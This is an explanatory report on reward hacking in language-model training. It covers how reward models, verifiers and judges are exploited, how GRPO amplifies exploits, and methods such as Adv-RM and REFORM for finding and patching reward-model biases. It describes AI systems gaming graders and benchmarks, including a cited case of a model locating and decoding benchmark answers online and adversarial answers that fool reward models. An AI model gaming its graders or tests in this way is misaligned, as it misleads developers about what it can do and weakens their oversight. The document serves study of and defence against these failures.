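# Reward hacking: finding, classifying and patching exploits of reward models and verifiers, and testing that they stay fixed

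## How graders produce reward, and how training finds their faults

Developers train and test AI systems with automatic scores. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

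The learning algorithm correctly raised the score it was built to raise, but that score was a poor proxy for racing. OpenAI suggested that human demonstrations or human feedback might work better than points. Much of the later training of language models did rely on feedback, though a score learned from feedback is also a proxy.

### What graders work from

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It receives a prompt, produces an answer or a series of actions, and gets a number called the reward. A grader is whatever computes the reward. Graders for language models differ mainly in the information available to them.

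A reward model is a language model trained on human or AI preferences between answers. It takes in a prompt and one finished answer. In the standard design, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), it outputs a single number computed from its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). It has no reference answer for comparison and does not run code, so a confident false statement lowers the score only if the preference data happened to penalise such statements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists authoritative tone and formatting among the features that reliably won approval from human raters and that the model being trained can produce more easily than substance.

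A verifier decides whether an answer passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes three kinds. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Execution-based checkers run a program against unit tests or put a proof through a proof checker. Model-based verifiers use a language model to make the comparison. An answer checker does not check the reasoning before the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. A test suite covers only the inputs its author included, so a program can pass it and still fail on every other input.

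A judge is a language model whose prompt contains grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer. Lambert reprints the instructions for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, under which the judge must compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy and depth and disregard their order and length. Such instructions do not remove a judge's biases. For instance, language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models. A judge that receives only text also cannot check whether a test run described in an answer took place.

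A rubric is a written list of criteria for one prompt, which a judge applies item by item. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric has ten items, including that there are exactly five artifacts, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the answer conveys a sense of intrigue. No item requires the artifacts to be real, though one general principle is that the answer should communicate clearly and accurately. A policy could therefore satisfy almost the whole rubric by inventing five plausible artifacts.

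### From preferences to a score

Preference data for a reward model come in pairs: two answers to the same prompt, and a record of which one a person chose. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss on each pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), which here is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

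The same formula turns a tendency among raters into extra reward. Suppose that raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 73 times in 100. The scores that best fit those choices put the longer answer about one point ahead. Although the raters chose the shorter answer more than a quarter of the time, a policy that maximises the score can gain that point on every answer by making it longer.

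### How training amplifies an exploit

An exploit is a specific way of earning reward without doing the task. Training can find one whenever the policy happens to sample it and the grader accepts it, with no deliberate search. The arithmetic is easy to follow in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers and the grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which applies equally to every token in the answer. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated policy then generates the next group.

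In this example, a model makes eight attempts at a hard coding task. Six are honest and fail the tests, and two pass by using an exploit. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each exploit therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each honest failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training on these advantages makes the exploit more likely and the honest approaches less likely, even if one honest attempt was a single bug away from working. The next group may contain three or four exploits. The table shows how the advantages change as more attempts use the exploit, assuming all the others are honest failures.

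| Exploits among eight attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

An exploit gets the strongest push when it is the only one in its group, because its reward is then furthest above the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect. Without the division, a lone exploit among eight attempts would have an advantage of 0.875, and each of two exploits would have 0.75. With it, the advantages are 2.65 and 1.73. Lambert explains that a small standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed, so some variants of GRPO leave the division out.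 On hard prompts, few honest attempts succeed, so an exploit is often one of the few attempts rewarded. Once six of the eight attempts are exploits, the push down on each honest attempt is three times as strong as the push up on each exploit. When all eight are exploits, every advantage is zero, and the prompt no longer pushes the policy away from the exploit.

If a group holds one correct program and two exploits, all three get the same advantage of +1.29, so the correct program does little by itself to counter the exploits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) generalise this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or training on a verifier's verdicts). They divide answers into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones, and note that the training objective contains only the total probability of acceptance, so reward can rise while correctness falls. If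 acceptance rises from 40% to 60% of answers while hacks rise from 10% to 50% of accepted answers, correct answers fall from 36% to 30% of all answers. They also derive a feedback loop, which arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. The loop can run in reverse when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour correct answers over hacks.

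### Why some exploits spread and others die out

Many errors that a grader accepts never come to dominate a training run. The policy must produce the error often enough for reward to reinforce it, and the grader must reward it fairly reliably. Gupta and Joshi summarise arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers with a particular trigger. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", and stalled at 64.3% when it was the opening word "Certainly". When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

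Earlier training can increase how often a model hacks at the start of reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a testbed that trains models on a faulty reward and uses the true reward only to measure how far the faulty one has drifted from it. Most off-the-shelf models showed no strong tendency to hack in this testbed, but after fine-tuning on data in which 5% of the examples contained hacks, most began to hack during reinforcement learning.

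Researchers disagree about how much of a trained model's hacking comes from reinforcement learning and how much the model had already. Theory favours the starting model as the main source. If training includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model and reaches its optimum, it raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them don't change. But real training takes gradient steps on weights that all prompts share, often with little or no such penalty. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the effect of those steps using a small network and 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, and they varied how many problems shared a wrong answer.

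Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up about 12.8% of rewarded answers. Where each wrong answer worked on a single problem, the share fell to 2.5%. Where one wrong answer worked on all 64, the share ended at 16.0% on average, but runs varied so much that the rise could be chance. At a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the shared weights. Training on a problem where a given wrong answer is rewarded makes that answer more likely on the other problems too, and training on a problem where it is rejected makes it less likely. This is a toy setting, and the direction of the change depended on the learning rate, but the results give a reason to worry more about an exploit that works on most tasks than about one that works on a single task.

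### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. If "right" means doing the task as intended, every successful exploit involves a false positive. But not every false positive comes from an exploit, since weak tests can also pass a genuine attempt at the task that has a bug.

Some graders mostly reject right answers, while others also accept many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of notation. For example, a string comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. On the MATH-500 problem set, one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model used as a checker produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

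The harm a grading error does in training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can learn to cause it. Random errors mostly slow learning down. One model in the survey reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, although another model collapsed with 30% flipped. A false positive that the policy can trigger at will does more harm, as the "python" result shows. False negatives become a concern again when someone repairs a grader, because the easiest way to make it accept fewer wrong answers is to make it accept fewer answers overall.

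### Hacking in training and gaming a test

When a policy hacks its grader during training, the weight update makes the behaviour more common. Gaming a test after training doesn't change the model's weights, but the score no longer measures its ability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples of both. In March 2026 Anthropic documented two runs in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. Sixteen other attempts failed.

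The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites image models trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. The models learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Fixing a benchmark corrects the score without changing the model, while fixing a training grader helps only the models that train on it afterwards. A model that learned an exploit before the fix may keep using it wherever a similar flaw exists.

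### Two names, neither of which implies intent

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines that term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition covers a pupil who copies homework as well as a game-playing agent that circles its boat in a lagoon to collect points instead of finishing the race. "Reward hacking" is a term from reinforcement learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally as optimising a stand-in reward in a way that lowers the true one, and proves that over all stochastic policies only trivial pairs of rewards are safe from it. Writers on language models now use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" almost interchangeably. "Reward tampering" is narrower and means that the system alters the reward signal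 itself or whatever stores it.

Both names describe a system's behaviour and leave open what, if anything, it intended. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a faulty specification. According to Rogero, early systems found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training reinforced it. Recent language models are harder to describe this way because they often write out their reasoning first. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72% of the hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such text is useful evidence of how a model arrived at an exploit, but the flaw in the grader is the same whether or not the model intended to exploit it.

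### Find, classify, patch, retest

A task is hackable if its grader accepts at least one exploit. Work on a faulty grader has four steps: finding exploits, classifying them, patching them, and testing that they stay fixed. Finding an exploit takes information from outside the grader, such as a hidden test or a human audit of a sample of answers. Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from a complete training log, with every answer, verdict and gradient, whether the accepted answers include hacks, because the log would look the same if all of them were correct.

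Classifying an exploit means identifying which flaw let it through. Published schemes vary. Wang and colleagues, for example, use four levels, ranging from surface features of the text to tampering with the environment. The schemes have the same practical use, because the kind of flaw determines where to make the repair.

A patch, or hardening, changes the grader or its surroundings so that the grader rejects the exploit but still accepts legitimate solutions. The number of errors a patch removes is a poor guide to its value. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, two patches that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

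Retesting runs the exploit, and preferably variants of it, against the patched grader. It requires both the attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate attempts to cheat that earn the reward, and the benign solve rate, which is the share of honest attempts that the grader accepts. A grader that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so the retest should at least include a reference solution, one already known to be correct. Developers can keep the exploit as a regression test, rerunning it after every later change to see whether the fault has returned. For the boat race, the patch might award points for progress along the course. The retest would then send one boat back to the lagoon to check that circling no longer earns reward, and another around the track to check that racing does.

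## Preference reward models: a liking for goblins, and a search for such biases

A reward model trained on preferences can score answers higher for a feature that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened in ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, and no evaluation score fell, so the habit grew for months before anyone found its cause.

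### How OpenAI noticed and traced the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

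GPT-5.4 used the words even more. A second analysis found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of the traffic. Nerdy's standing instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which explains part of the difference. But mentions had also risen from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

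The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, whereas the expected figure would be near 50% if the words had made no difference.

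OpenAI published no figure for the size of the bonus, but even a small one can matter. Suppose a policy being trained with GRPO writes eight equally playful answers. Six score 7.0, and two that mention goblins score 7.1. The group's standard deviation is 0.043, so each goblin answer has an advantage of +1.73, the same as each of two exploits among eight attempts at a coding task. Real answers differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect, but a consistent bonus adds up over many updates.

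### How the habit spread, and what OpenAI changed

Training applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. As mentions of goblins rose in answers given with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the first setting to the second.

The goblin habit could also spread through reused training data. Developers often take answers that a model generated during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so a model trained on them would mention goblins more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses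 of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing the creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt telling the model not to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. It suppresses the words in Codex but does not change the model's weights. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after these training changes, so it does not show how well they worked.

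### What a matched comparison isolates

An audit that ignored the task could easily have mistaken a difference between questions for a liking for goblins. Suppose that answers about fantasy games often mention goblins and score 8 on average, while answers about tax never mention them and score 5. Answers with goblins would then have the higher average even if the reward model gave the word no weight. Comparing answers to the same question removes this effect.

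The answers still differ in other ways. One that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and OpenAI wanted the Nerdy reward to favour playfulness. To isolate the effect of the word, one can replace "goblin" with a neutral word in a single answer and score both versions.

*DynaCF* (2026) makes a measurement out of such edits. It starts from a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and rewrites the chosen answer as y′, with the same content but neutral formatting, length or tone. It then compares two margins:

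m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

m′ = R(x, y′) − R(x, y⁻)

The size of the change in margin is |m − m′|, which equals the change in the chosen answer's score because the rejected answer's score cancels out. A second measure is whether m′ is negative, meaning that the rejected answer now scores higher. For example, if the chosen answer scores 3.0, its plain version 1.9 and the rejected answer 2.2, the margin goes from 0.8 to −0.3. The edit lowered the chosen answer's score by 1.1 points and reversed the preference, although the content stayed the same. The method records a sensitivity of zero when it has no valid edit for a pair, so a zero can also mean that the pair was not tested.

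These measurements require someone to know which feature to edit. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for such features automatically. It takes 50 pairs of answers and generates possible reasons for the reward model's choice in each. It keeps a reason only if human raters preferred the other answer and edits in both directions confirm that the feature affects the reward model's choice. The human ratings are needed because people may also value a feature that raises the score. Developers can keep the edited pairs as regression tests.

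### Length, confidence and other style biases

Length is the best-known bias of preference reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for it in five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For each school mathematics problem in the test, they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a padded version of the correct answer (477). A reward model without a length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

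All five models failed this test, but in different directions. The oldest, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models penalised padding. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers but overcorrected, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one.

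The models agreed more on confidence, and all five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge came before a correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also found that scores depended on the order of the answer options and on how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. Some style features are easy to count, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and paragraphing by the number of blank lines.

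Fein and colleagues reduced some of the biases without retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a "length direction". Removing each activation's component along this direction, just before the model computes its score, reduced the length bias and left accuracy on a general benchmark nearly unchanged. The same method worked for hedging and answer order. It did much less for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and for the bias towards particular models' styles, which no single direction captured well.

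### The true score rises, then falls

The harm such a bias does depends on how hard a policy optimises against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

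They used two methods of optimization, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no change to the policy's weights. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the initial policy's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. They defined a distance d = √KL. For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from n, with natural logarithms throughout:

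KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold reward R, measured from the initial policy's average, then followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

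The table gives a toy example for best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The numbers are invented, and the proxy score equals d.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d, also the proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing among 60,000 answers gives a true score hardly better than choosing among four, though the proxy score is four times as high. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. Past its peak, the true score falls slowly at first, so going modestly too far does little harm.

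Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their gold reward held up for longer. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

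Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If the error is independent of quality and varies as much as quality does, the gold reward keeps rising, at about half the rate of the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and a policy can keep lengthening its answers long after this stops improving them. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

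Retraining the reward model on fresh answers should therefore delay the fall. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so going from eight rounds to sixteen adds no more than going from one to two. Wang and colleagues also report in their survey that the gains from repeated retraining shrink.

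### What later work confirmed and revised

The curve also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from these algorithms, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

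Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived one by treating the task as picking the best of many random draws with the help of M noisy comparisons. The largest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or the KL allowed. This accounts for the early rise with √KL and adds a ceiling that depends on the data, but it does not describe the later fall. The ceiling rises slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

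Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The rule fitted the peak gold reward far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used creative writing to compare graders that reason before writing a verdict with graders that write one immediately. The reasoning graders were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained against them reached a lower peak score from a larger gold grader. This contrasts with weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that two reward models with equal error on held-out preferences would withstand optimization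 equally well.

In one run with a reasoning grader, the policy's gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, a policy trained with an untuned version of the same grader was rated 542. The two kinds of grader also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a follow-up with a different gold grader was inconclusive. Even so, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set may not reliably predict how well it will work in training.

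### Why removing one bias may not be enough

Penalizing a known bias in a reward model can lead the policy to exploit another one instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the shift.

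An audit on a fixed set of answers cannot rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on such a set, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in it. This is because a trained policy can produce answers outside the set, and two reward models that give the same scores within the set may score those answers differently. Of the 30 published repair methods they surveyed, none came with enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved. They recommend optimising against the repaired reward model from at least two starting policies, then measuring the true reward along with length, confidence and sycophancy.

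By that standard, counting how often OpenAI's next model mentions goblins would not be enough to show that the repair had worked. Testers would also need to look for new tics, which nobody can fully list in advance.

### Adv-RM: training a policy to find the errors

Instead of guessing at biases, researchers can have an optimiser search for them before the real training begins. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called Adv-RM. It trains a separate adversarial policy to write answers that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low, and uses this disagreement as a sign that the target is wrong.

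The method first puts both models' scores on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prompt x it sets a threshold T(x), the average score that the target gives to an ordinary model's answers. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the adversarial policy receives

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T(x)

R₁ − C otherwise

where C is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. The policy must therefore convince the target before disagreement earns it anything. The weight λ is well above 1, because a policy rewarded for disagreement alone might find good answers that one model rates good and the other excellent. With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, an answer that scores +1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 1 + 20 = 21. An answer that scores +2 on both earns 2 − 20 = −18.

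Each round of Adv-RM then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the adversarial policy by reinforcement learning and collect its answers.
2. Keep those that score above the threshold and produce unusually strong disagreement, at least 1.96 standard deviations above what ordinary answers produce.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target rates above average. Label the ordinary answer as preferred and the adversarial one as rejected.
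4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model in the same way.

People don't label the new pairs, so the method depends on disagreement reliably indicating low quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the adversarial policy's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding extreme failures, but of little use as a penalty on every answer in training.

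### How well the attacks and repairs worked

In a test with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target reward model scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Ordinary over-optimization, in which a policy trains against the target for three times the best number of steps, succeeded on about 1%. The over-optimized policy's answers often remained good, with quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM's success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16% when the two reward models had equal weights, and to zero without the threshold.

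They also attacked three leading public reward models. No gold reward was available, so they counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above another answer but a judge preferred the other answer. The adversarial policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the reward models it attacked.

| Target reward model | Success according to human annotators | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
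|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The figure for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model depends heavily on whether humans or language models judge the answers. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial answers may fool language-model judges as well. The human annotators saw only 50 examples per method, but their verdicts leave little doubt that the attacks generally worked.

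Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Known exploits of one reward model may therefore be a poor test of another.

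After two rounds of repair, the attack no longer succeeded. The main benefit for later training was stability. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against conventional ones. In the experiments with a gold reward, their best performance was only slightly higher. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole procedure took 672 hours on A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

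Adding adversarial examples improved results up to about 1,000 examples and then made them worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to how similar the examples were to each other. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a comparable limit when it combined several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained against the resulting reward models drifted less from their starting point, but the strongest adversarial training made the reward model worse at predicting ordinary preferences than it had been before. A medium-strength version predicted them better than the strongest.

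### REFORM: using the reward model to find its own failures

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presented REFORM, a method that looks for good answers that the reward model scores low and bad answers that it scores high. REFORM needs no second reward model, because it infers an answer's quality from which policy wrote it. A policy trained on the preference data should write mostly good answers, and a policy trained on the same data with every preference reversed should write mostly bad ones.

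The method builds each answer one token at a time. To produce a bad answer with a high score, the reversed policy proposes its most likely next tokens, the reward model scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the search picks the token that raises the score most. A further term in the search is meant to keep the text fluent. To produce a good answer with a low score, the normal policy proposes the tokens and the search picks the one that lowers the score most. The reward model was trained on complete answers, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide, but using them avoids the need to generate a full answer for every candidate token.

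REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence the model most. It keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks the resulting pair wrongly. It then adds the pair to the training data with the right label and retrains the model. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method mainly on reward models based on Mistral 7B, using two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. For the first dataset, the training data grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

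They then altered test answers by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. These changes generally reduced the ranking accuracy of the retrained reward models less than that of the originals, though capitals were a partial exception. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test examples, so the drops amount to three and nine answers, too few to show a real loss. Policies trained with the new reward models were about as fluent as before and somewhat less harmful, according to a language-model judge.

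Bukharin and colleagues attacked far larger reward models than REFORM did, asked people to check the results, and measured how long later training stayed stable. But they tested the repaired models with the same kind of attack that had supplied the repair data. REFORM tested its repairs with four alterations that its search had not used, which is a better test of whether a repair generalises, although these cover only a few simple changes to the text.

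### Biases that the models share

Adv-RM's search steers away from any feature that both reward models overrate equally, because its formula subtracts λ times the second model's score from the target model's. Suppose that both models give an extra b points for mentioning a goblin. Once an answer is above the threshold, adding a goblin changes the adversarial policy's reward by b − λb. With λ = 10 and b = 1, that is a loss of 9 points. At this λ, the search also misses an unequal bias unless the second model's bonus is less than a tenth of the target's. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss an answer that all the reward models wrongly rate as good.

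The results of Fein and colleagues suggest that searching for disagreement between reward models could find some biases and miss others. Their older reward model favoured padding and several newer ones penalised it, so comparing old with new could expose a length bias. But all five models overrated confident wrong answers, so the search would probably miss that bias. Still, models do not need to differ much for the search to find something. In Adv-RM's test with a gold reward, the two reward models had learned from the same data in a different order, and the attack still succeeded every time.

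An attacker can also be trained without a second model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trains one using only the target's score and finds high-scoring strings that are not natural language. These are obviously bad answers, so no second model is needed to check them. The approach helps less with fluent answers, whose quality is less obvious.

REFORM could catch some biases that every reward model shares. If the word "goblins" raises a bad answer's score enough and the reversed policy proposes it, the search can pick it and label the resulting answer as rejected. REFORM has more trouble with biases in the preference data. If raters favoured confident answers regardless of accuracy, the normal policy learns to write them, REFORM treats them as good, and the original pairs keep reinforcing the preference. REFORM can also use the reward model to steer the policies that generate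 its good and bad answers. When it does, the labels may inherit the reward model's errors. Fresh human ratings, as in *RewardExplainer*, can reveal a bias that reward models share, but only if the raters do not have it too.

Both searches look for individual answers that score higher than they deserve, and neither was designed to find a fault like the goblins. An answer that mentions a goblin once, where it fits, may be perfectly good. The fault was how often the word appeared across many answers, and OpenAI found it by counting words across ChatGPT's traffic and comparing one release with the next.

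## Judges that accept almost empty answers

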